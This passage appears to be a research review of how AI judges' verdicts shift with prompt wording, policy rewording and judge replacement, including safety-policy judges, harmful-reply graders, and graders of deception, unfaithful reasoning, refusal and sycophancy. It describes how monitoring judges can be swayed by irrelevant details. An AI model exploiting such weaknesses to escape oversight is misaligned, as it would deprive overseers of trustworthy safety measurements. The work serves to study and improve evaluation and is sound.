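Changes in individual verdicts matter more if they change which model ranks higher. Subasic and colleagues had one judge score four models under five wordings, with 100 items per task. On one set of conversations, the ranking for overall quality never changed. But when the judge scored whether answers to reading questions were correct, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

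One would expect the opposite from the kappa scores, since judges agreed with themselves more on correctness (0.47) than on overall quality (0.28). The likely reason is that a ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If two models answer 90 and 91 questions correctly, a net change of two verdicts reverses their order, whereas if they answer 60 and 80, many verdicts may change without affecting the order. Strong models probably do about equally well on reading questions with short, factual answers, which would make their ranking easy to change.

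Some of these reversals could be noise, because the study doesn't compare them with rankings from repeated identical prompts. But repeats at this near-zero temperature agreed closely, so noise is unlikely to explain all of them.

### The case that poor scoring exaggerates sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that researchers have overestimated how much wording affects language models. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each, and graded the answers in two ways. The conventional method used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, it treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. For questions about stories, it counted matching words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the correct answer was "50 years". The other method used an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to compare each answer with the correct one.

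The judge made the models look much more stable than the conventional method did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings was 0.28 with the conventional method and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The study's main table gives 0.90 for the judge, but that figure includes three proprietary models that the conventional method's figure leaves out. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave rankings as consistent as the judge's. The problem was therefore that the rules were too rigid, and an AI judge is only one way to fix that.

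For the study, people also marked 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 wordings. The answers to a question were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. The study presents this as evidence of stability. Twelve wordings give a model many chances to make a mistake, but rewording, perhaps along with noise, still changed whether the model was right on more than a quarter of the questions. These changes largely cancel out in a model's average accuracy, which is why the average looks stable.

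Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the experiment concerns the model being graded, whereas they study the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* reworded the questions put to the models but kept the judge's prompt essentially fixed within each benchmark. It shows that a judge can handle answers in different formats, but it didn't test the effect of rewording the judge's own instructions. The judge was also given the correct answer, which makes its task much easier than rating coherence. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the models' measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, so almost any competent judge may be good enough for matching responses to a known answer.

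The reply is sound, but rigid scoring can also distort tests of judges, including *JudgeSense*, which counts unreadable answers as disagreements. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged relevance, 33% of its answers were unreadable on one side of the comparison and 12% on the other. Much of its apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from the format of its answers, so the researchers don't treat that result as evidence about wording. Unreadable answers can't explain their largest effect, which was on judgments of coherence, because fewer than 1% of any judge's answers there were unreadable.

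### Why the estimates differ

Much of the contrast comes from whether a study measures individual verdicts or averages. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that their judges' average ratings were very close to the human average across different prompts and scales. *JudgeSense* counts every changed verdict, including changes that would cancel out in an average, so the same judge can produce both results.

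The difference between raw agreement and kappa may explain most of the gap between the two large studies on yes/no tasks. In *JudgeSense*, half the statements are true and half false, and judges gave the same answer across wordings for about 91% of them. With that even split, 91% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.8. Subasic and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.34 on their yes/no tasks, but their original prompt matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If the other wordings matched the majority about as often, any two would agree on roughly 90% of items, almost the same as in *JudgeSense*.

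Agreement of 90% is compatible with a kappa of 0.34 if about 92% of the verdicts were "yes". That is plausible for a question such as whether a chatbot's reply is understandable, since nearly all replies are. The low kappa then reflects disagreement over which few replies should get a "no".

The subjectivity of a question explains less of the effect of rewording than one might expect. Subasic and colleagues found more agreement on whether evidence supported an answer than on whether a reply was interesting, but the prompts for the first task also described all five scores. In *JudgeSense*, rewording affected judgments of which reply was better slightly less than judgments of whether a statement was true. Its prompts about truth don't include the correct answer, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Judgments on factual questions may be stable under rewording only when the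 prompt contains the relevant facts.

Newer models are sometimes more stable across wordings, but not always. Rewording affected Gemini 3.7 Flash less than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four *JudgeSense* tasks. On coherence, its agreement across wordings was 0.840, compared with 0.688 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Llama 4 Scout was less stable than the older Llama 3.3 70B on every task.

Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak. They compared GPT-5.1's scores with GPT-4o's and found a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries. These kappas measure agreement between the two models. GPT-5.1 could disagree with GPT-4o about summaries even if its own scores stayed the same under every wording.

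### Rewording the prompt or replacing the judge

Developers often replace a judge when a better model comes out, and this can also change the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared how four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model judged the same responses.

How much replacing the judge changed accuracy depended on the models and the dataset. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to be difficult for judges, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion version raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Replacing one MiniMax release with the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on any dataset of paired responses. The largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, and no judge was the most accurate on every dataset.

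These figures are not directly comparable with the wording effect, because verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same. A new release that changes accuracy by 2.2 points may therefore change more than 2.2% of verdicts. A 15.4-point rise in accuracy requires at least 15.4% of verdicts to change. That is about three times the average effect of rewording on preference in *JudgeSense*, although the items are different and LLMBar is designed to be hard.

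Yang and colleagues also reworded the prompt on LLMBar, but only as a check on their main results. They report that the model families kept the same ranking and that stronger judges were more stable, but they give no figures. Swapping the order of the two responses clearly affected even good judges. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested both a change of judge and a change of prompt in one small study. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini changed the majority verdict on 7 of 29 questions (24%), and switching to a second prompt changed the verdict in 5 of 20 cases (25%). These similar rates are weak evidence that the two changes matter equally, because the two responses to each question were almost equally good, so any small change could change the verdict. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and in three of the seven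 disagreements between judges, one judge called a tie instead of picking the other response. Both judges are older OpenAI models.

Subasic and colleagues list the choice of model as the largest source of variation in agreement, ahead of wording. Their two kappas are consistent with that ranking if 0.24 combines models and wordings and 0.40 covers wordings alone. On current evidence, switching to a much stronger or weaker judge probably changes more verdicts than carefully paraphrasing the prompt. When two judges are of similar quality, nobody has shown whether switching between them or rewording the prompt has the larger effect.

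In *JudgeSense*, rewording affected coherence scores more than five times as much for the most sensitive judge as for the least sensitive, so wording that made little difference with an old judge can matter with a new one. A developer can check for this by giving both judges the same items under the same two wordings, with repeats. This also shows whether a prompt that worked well with the old judge works well with the new one.

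## Rewording safety policies and other alignment measures

The prompt for a safety judge is often a written policy. As Palla, Redondo García and colleagues point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), companies used to turn a moderation policy into a large set of human labels and train a classifier on them, so one annotator's misreading of a clause could average out. When a model reads the policy directly, there are no annotators to average over, and the wording of a clause can affect every verdict that depends on it.

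Weng and colleagues, whose judges read such a policy and label an AI agent's actions "safe" or "unsafe", measured how much this matters.

### A test with two sides

A judge can be stable without following the policy. Weng and colleagues therefore require verdicts both to stay the same when annotators have certified two versions of the policy as equivalent in meaning and to move towards "safe" when the policy becomes more lenient.

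The basic policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation. The equivalent rewrites restructure its sentences, replace words with synonyms, or move exceptions to the front. For the second part of the test, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of behaviour. Sharing user data is unsafe under the strict policy unless the user authorised that exact recipient, while under the lenient policy it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if it causes significant harm. When in doubt, the judge is supposed to answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

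The records came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Each ASSEBench record has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient standard. The researchers called a record clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they didn't.

### What equivalent rewrites changed

The middle columns show flips beyond the repeat baseline, in percentage points. The last column shows all flips between the strict and lenient policies.

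| Judge | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites changed the verdicts of three of the four small judges more than repetition did. They had no such effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. Most of the effects on the small judges were modest, and only Gemini's combined figure exceeded the researchers' five-point threshold for practical importance. Of the twelve results for individual rewrites, only Gemini's result for restructured sentences stayed above five points across its entire margin of error.

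Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. The researchers argue that the order of clauses implies no priority, so it should not affect a judge that reads the whole policy. But they accept that moving a clause to the front may make it stand out more.

One of their cases shows how this could happen. An agent had republished copyrighted health information from a public website, and both human labels were "safe". With the original policy, DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs. When the exceptions were moved to the front, it answered "unsafe" and explained that the agent had shared private or confidential information without verified authorisation. The authorisation clause didn't apply, because the information was public, but it seems to have influenced the verdict. However, the judge's explanation may not be what produced the verdict, and the synonym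 version also changed it to "unsafe".

The effect of moving exceptions on DeepSeek's verdicts is the most dependable result in the study. It was 9.5 points when the researchers collected the verdicts again, 4.1 points on a third set of records and 7.2 points with a different basic policy. The effect of restructuring sentences on Gemini's verdicts fell from 10.4 points to 2.1 in the second collection, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

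The ranking of the judges was even less stable. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second, at 6.1 points. A developer therefore can't choose a judge from the table and assume that its verdicts will stay the same when a different policy is edited.

### Do judges follow the policy?

Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

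Weng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real changes and meaningless ones "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. The lenient policy flipped nearly eight times as many of DeepSeek's verdicts as moving the exceptions did, and even for Gemini, it had more than three times the effect of restructuring the sentences. The conclusion better fits the milder change of replacing "must not" with "should avoid", which had an effect of between −2.5 and 6.1 points on the small judges, about the same as the equivalent rewrites. But annotators often thought such mild edits didn't change the meaning, and a judge could reasonably call an action unsafe under either version.

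Judges may also overreact to the lenient policy. On clear records, people gave the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, so judges should rarely change their verdicts. Yet the four small judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on these records, not far below the 34% to 78% on ambiguous ones. The two policies may have differed more than the two human standards did, particularly because they gave opposite instructions about doubtful cases. The test scores only the direction of the changes, so a judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would get full marks.

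Deleting a rule gives a sharper test because the right answer is known. *LPG* (2026) tested small models that screened content against a list of rules. It removed only the rule that an item broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this task, switched in only 36%, so many of its verdicts apparently did not depend on the rule that justified them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with images. Models often recognise risky content but don't revise their decision when a different policy applies.

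Judges can be just as unresponsive to a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of the replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. Reversed criteria can be confusing to apply, but a judge that gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite must be wrong about one of them.

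Other robustness tests change the reply and keep the criteria fixed. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), damaged replies from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, but adding irrelevant text lowered them much less. The irrelevant text often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before a score dropped by a quarter. The rubric may be at fault, because a list of medical facts that a reply should mention gives the judge no reason to penalise padding. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also paraphrases or inverts the replies.

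### Safe-first wording and irrelevant details

Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy to describe safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Compared with repeats, this raised the flip rate by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.0 for DeepSeek, 6.8 for Claude Haiku and 9.7 for Gemini. The flips leaned towards "safe" for every small judge except Claude Haiku. The evidence for this lean is strong only for GPT-5.4-mini (p = 0.003), which flipped barely more often than on repeats.

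A shift towards "safe" may be correct here. The new version can change which verdict the policy favours when evidence is incomplete, so the researchers did not class it as equivalent to the original.

Version numbers and review notes should not affect the verdicts, but GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku all judged more records unsafe when the researchers added them. DeepSeek changed ten verdicts (5%), the same rate as when the prompt was repeated unchanged, but nine of the ten moved towards "unsafe". Claude Haiku gave the clearest result, with seven changes, all towards "unsafe", compared with a change rate of only 0.7% on repeats. Gemini changed five verdicts, in both directions.

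The researchers suggest that such details make a policy seem stricter. They did not test this explanation, but a developer can avoid the problem by removing document headers and revision notes before putting a policy into a prompt.

### A score that penalises noise

Weng and colleagues combine their results in a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is best and negative results count as 0:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × wrong-way share + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

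The wrong-way share is the proportion of flips that went towards "unsafe" when the policy became more lenient. A flip is unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite, and the unreasonable share is the proportion of unreasonable flips among all flips the rewrites produced.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips and no wrong-way flips, but 31% of its flips were unreasonable. Its score is therefore

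1 − 5 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.31) = 0.535

The published figure is 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". The whole deduction comes from the unreasonable share. But equivalent rewrites flipped no more of this judge's verdicts than repeating the same wording did, so the 31% describes where the judge's random variation fell.

Random noise alone would produce a similar result. For most of the judges, two-thirds of the records with ambiguity labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If flips occurred at random, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable. A judge with a little random noise and no sensitivity to wording would score 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.40, below GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfectly consistent judge would score 1, so the measure penalises inconsistency whatever its cause.

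GPT-5.4-mini scored best, at 0.70, but it had an advantage because only half of its labelled records were clear. Random flips would therefore give it an unreasonable share of 30% and a score of 0.55. Its actual share was 18%, still well below chance. DeepSeek's was 43%, close to the 40% expected by chance.

The multiplier of 5 exaggerates the differences between judges. The researchers chose it so that the worst score, which Gemini gets if every unreadable answer counts as a flip, would fall near zero. They then describe the gap between 0.70 and 0.03 as more than a factor of 20. Without the multiplier, the two scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

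The scores were also unstable. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers collected the data again. With the second policy it was 0.66, the highest of the judges with a single score. The separate components, which the researchers also publish on a "Judge Card", are more informative than the total.

### How much reaches the final result

Equivalent rewrites of the policies largely preserved the order of the records, but 2.9% to 7.4% of records switched between pass and fail. The rank correlation between safety scores under the original and rewritten policies ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.94 for Claude Haiku.

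Weng and colleagues don't report the direction of these crossings, so the effect on the overall failure rate is unknown. Some of the crossings would also happen if the judge were run again with the same wording. The correlations compare individual records, so they can't show whether one agent would overtake another.

Changing the judge made a larger difference in this study than rewording the policy. Pairs of small judges disagreed on 12% to 37% of the same records under the original policy. The study doesn't show that the judges were equally accurate, so some of this disagreement may be because some judges were less accurate than others.

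### Rewording a grader of harmful replies

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found much larger shifts in the overall result. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, all of which a safe chatbot should refuse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply with twelve different prompts. All twelve defined a harmful reply as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request. Half told the judge to assess each claim separately, and half asked for an overall judgement. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

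These are the shares of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful:

| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall judgement, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall judgement, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The highest rate is nearly three times the lowest. Within a single type of prompt, changing only the wording moved the rate by up to 20 points. Zhang did not measure how much the rate varies when the same prompt is rerun, but 20 points is about 80 replies, and random flips at temperature 0 are very unlikely to produce such a large shift in one direction.

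The effect was much smaller for models that rarely gave harmful replies. GPT-4.1's harmful-reply rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar rates, changed places in the ranking.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose rate moved by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate for all six models varied. The definition of harm fits these requests badly, because a reply that reproduces a song's lyrics is itself a copy rather than information that enables copying. The judge has to decide whether that counts as harm, and the wording seems to influence the decision. The rate for harassment didn't move because the judge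 called none of those replies harmful under any prompt, which is little evidence of how it would treat borderline ones.

It isn't clear why the third wording gave such high rates. Zhang suggests that calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" made it stricter, but the rates were just as high when the prompt gave the judge no role. In those prompts, the first wording begins "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric", and the third begins "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The paper prints only these opening instructions, so the cause may be elsewhere in the prompts. No one confirmed that the wordings were equivalent, and the study has no human labels to show which rate is right. An appendix also gives GLM-5's range as 6.4 points instead of the 18.6 in the main results.

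In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judges, and GLM-5 received only the third wordings. Zhang reports that GLM-5 called more replies harmful than the other two judges did, but it looked stricter because of its prompts. With the same wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called an average of about 17% of replies harmful, compared with GLM-5's 14.2%.

### Honesty, deception, refusal and sycophancy

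No published study appears to have tested graders of these four traits with equivalent wordings and compared how often their verdicts changed with how often they changed when the same prompt was repeated. The closest experiments change the definition or the judge.

One measure of honesty is whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 such cases. A system that searched for telltale phrases and then consulted three models found an acknowledgement in 82.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

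The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's stated opinion. The first system counted 97.3% of these cases as honest and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 of their 885 disagreements, only the first system counted the case as honest, as one would expect if Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter standard. The choice of method also affected the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve by one method and seventh by the other. Young changed both the judge and the definition, so these results don't measure the effect of rewording.

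In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a new judge prompt raised one model's measured deception rate from 23.5% to 30.0%. The new prompt was deliberately stricter, covering any attempt to make the reader believe something that the context doesn't support. Human labels matched its verdict in 55 of 81 cases where the two prompts gave different results. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports that its judges agreed with people 97% of the time, but that figure applies only to the judge prompt it used.

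Refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers questions about biological research, one judge labelled 58.1% of replies "non-responsive", including long technical answers. Counting these replies as refusals inflated several models' refusal rates, although the direction of the main comparisons did not change. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that judges given the same prompt flagged between 0% and 98.9% of refusals as biased. The prompt apparently did not make clear whether refusing to answer can count as bias.

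Sycophancy researchers have put more work into validation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for human and AI raters, developed over four studies with methods from psychological testing. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a judge using a prompt from earlier work matched the majority of three people 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. *SyPS* (2026) rewords the user's message but keeps the judge's rubric fixed, so that any change in the score comes from the model under test. This is the right design for studying the model, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the judge is to the wording of its rubric.

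Automated audits of misaligned behaviour also seem to lack a published rewording test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to run each audit conversation and to judge it, with a separate 1-to-10 rubric for each kind of failure. On the rubric for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing), a reply that mostly refuses but leaks some hedged help gets a 2 to 4, while "meaningful partial assistance" gets a 5 to 7. A reply that gives two useful steps surrounded by warnings could fit either description. The judge scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so how it classifies one such reply can determine the score for the whole audit.

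## Combining wordings and reporting the result

A developer who finds that a judge's scores depend on wording can average over several prompts or keep one prompt and report a wider margin of error. Testing more items, the usual way to make an average more precise, does not reduce the error that comes from the wording.

### Why more items don't help

Suppose a chatbot's pass rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the wordings a developer might reasonably have used. Testing 10,000 replies instead of 100 with a single wording gives a very precise pass rate for that wording, but that rate could still easily be 3 points away from the average across wordings.

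Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides this uncertainty into parts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to AI judges. For a single judge, a simplified version of the formula is

variance of the average score = I/n + W/k + X/(nk) + E/(nkr)

where n is the number of items, k the number of wordings and r the number of runs of each prompt. I is the variance between items, since some replies are better than others. W is the variance between wordings, as when one wording is stricter about everything. X is the interaction, which is large when the wordings disagree about particular items, and E is the noise between identical runs. More items shrink every part except W/k.

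For example, the standard deviations might be 40 points between items, 3 between wordings, 15 for the interaction and 20 for noise:

| Design | Calls to the judge | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one wording | 100 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 items, one wording | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 items, one wording | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 items, one wording, five runs | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 items, five wordings | 5,000 | 1.9 |
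| 10,000 items, five wordings | 50,000 | 1.4 |

The standard error can't fall below 3 with one wording, or below 3/√5 (about 1.3) with five. Running the same prompt five times takes as many judge calls as using five wordings but barely reduces the standard error.

A margin of error that ignores wording therefore becomes more misleading as the test grows. Messing used three judges and five prompts to score matches from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. With 100 matches, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt was reasonably reliable. With 2,000, it contained the average of all 15 combinations only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for a single judge and prompt. Some of that error came from the choice of judge rather than the wording.

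The figure of 1.3 depends on the five wordings being a fair, independent sample of those the developer might have used. Five paraphrases of one original probably share some of its quirks. If their deviations from the overall average correlate at 0.5, averaging them leaves an uncertainty of 2.3 points. The developer wouldn't notice, because a shared quirk shifts all five scores together. The five scores would vary by only about 2.1 points, which suggests an uncertainty of just under 1 point.

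A handful of wordings also gives a poor estimate of the spread in scores between wordings. If the scores from five wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could plausibly be from 1.8 to 8.6. With ten wordings, the range narrows to between 2.1 and 5.5. Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five paraphrases, which is enough to reduce the error but not to measure it well. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends six to ten, with two experts confirming that they are equivalent.

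### How much of the variance comes from wording

On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance of the average score to the choice of judge, 12.4% to the interaction between judge and wording, and less than 0.5% to wording alone. The same rewording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so its average effect across judges is close to zero, but a developer who uses only one judge gets the full shift for that judge.

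The percentages also appear to describe a design that already averages over five prompts and three judges. Working backwards with Messing's formula implies that, with one prompt and one judge, the interaction would account for nearly half of the variance, more than the choice of judge. This fits Messing's projection that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

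*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also attributes little variance to prompts, even when their interaction with the model is included. But it compared prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, so it provides little evidence about rewording.

Repeating the same prompt can't reveal any of this. In Kishore's worked example, three simulated judges rate 120 short texts using four prompts. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt have an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single score falls to 0.74 if the other judges and prompts are considered equally acceptable. Five runs of the same prompt raise it to 0.78, while four calls split across two prompts and two judges raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances behind these figures, so the figures illustrate the method and don't describe real judges.

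### Comparing two models under the same wordings

A comparison between models is often safer than a score for one model, because a shift common to both cancels out. Suppose a judge scores models A and B with five wordings:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 71 | +3 |
| 2 | 68 | 65 | +3 |
| 3 | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| 4 | 76 | 74 | +2 |
| 5 | 72 | 71 | +1 |
| Average | 72 | 71 | +1 |

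Wording 2 lowers both models' scores by the same amount relative to wording 1, but wording 3 reverses their ranking, perhaps because it mentions completeness and model B writes longer replies. Testing more replies would only confirm that B wins under wording 3.

A leads by an average of 1 point across the five wordings. The lead has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the average has a standard error of 1.3 points. Five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points. The five wordings together don't show which model is better, although a developer who had used only the first wording would have reported a 3-point lead for A.

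*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the same problem across judges instead of wordings. Adding items can't remove the error caused by a judge favouring particular models. On MT-Bench, two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77, and a single judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability with any number of items. The smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. This is larger than the median improvement in a sample of 60 published claims, which was 0.28 points.

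Having the judges choose between two replies, instead of scoring each one, almost eliminated their tendency to favour particular models. It may well do the same for the effect of wording, but Anand did not test this. The method also brought back position bias. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so the judge needs to see each pair in both orders.

### From many prompts to selective aggregation

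In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) called for benchmarks to use many prompts per task, when most used only one. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and had well over a hundred paraphrases of the instructions for most tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

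These were instructions to the models under test, and fixed rules scored the answers, so some of the variation may come from the rigid scoring that *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its use, and this proposal has held up better than the numbers. Average performance across prompts suits someone who wants a robust model, while performance with the best prompt suits a developer building a product around that prompt. For a judge, "best" has to mean closest to human labels, because otherwise the developer would be choosing the wording that gives the judged model the highest scores.

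Subasic and colleagues applied the idea to evaluator prompts. They combined the scores from five wordings in several ways and correlated the results with human scores on three datasets:

| Method | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score that more than half the wordings agree on | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
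| The same, with the average where no score has a majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Requiring a majority apparently leaves out the items on which the wordings disagree. Those are probably the hardest items, which may be why this method looks best. When the researchers used averages for the missing items, it did worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Simple averaging beat the original prompt on all three and kept every item. Some of its advantage may come from finer scores, since an average can fall between two whole numbers.

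Using five wordings takes about five times as much computation as using one, so the researchers also developed *selective aggregation*, which uses the extra wordings only where they seem necessary. The judge first scores an item with one prompt. A small classifier, trained on about 370,000 earlier cases, then uses the prompt and the item to predict whether that score will match the majority of the five wordings. If it predicts a match, the first score stands; otherwise, the judge scores the item with the other wordings.

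Subasic and colleagues report 86% of the robustness of using all five wordings, at about twice the cost of one prompt. The 86% is the share of decisions that matched those from all five wordings, not a measure of accuracy. The cost estimate is too low for rating scales because it assumes the classifier will accept the first score for 69% of all items. The classifier does so for 69% of the items where the first score is good enough, but it sends 85% of the others for more scoring. On rating scales, the first score matched a majority only 44% of the time, so 61% of items would need more scoring and the total cost would be about three times that of one prompt. Twice the cost is about right for yes/no questions, but there the first verdict nearly always matches the majority, so more scoring would add little.

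The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with an equal number of repeats of one prompt, so some of the benefit could come from repetition alone. In Xu and colleagues' tests of score order, repeats produced only a small part of the gain from varying the order, which suggests that variety matters here too. The classifier also needs training data, which a developer with a new kind of prompt won't have. When the wordings of a prompt produce no majority verdict, as happened with 41% of items on rating scales, the judge has no settled verdict to recover. A person should review those items, or the developer should define the criterion more clearly.

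### Choosing a wording after seeing the results

Reporting only the most favourable of several wordings turns random variation into bias. If scores vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points above the average, and the best of ten about 4.6.

Messing estimates how much a developer gains by submitting 27 equally good versions of a model to a leaderboard and publishing only the highest score. With one judge and one prompt, the expected gain is 56 points on Elo, the rating scale that Chatbot Arena borrowed from chess. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduces it to 32 points. As more matches accumulate, the gain falls to 7 points with the averaged scores, but only to 41 with a single judge and prompt.

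Researchers who use model-written labels to test hypotheses have the same freedom. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported.

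The average error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant result for 26% of the hypotheses with no effect, where about 5% would be normal. They also missed 32% of the real effects and reversed the direction of another 4%. Errors were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold.

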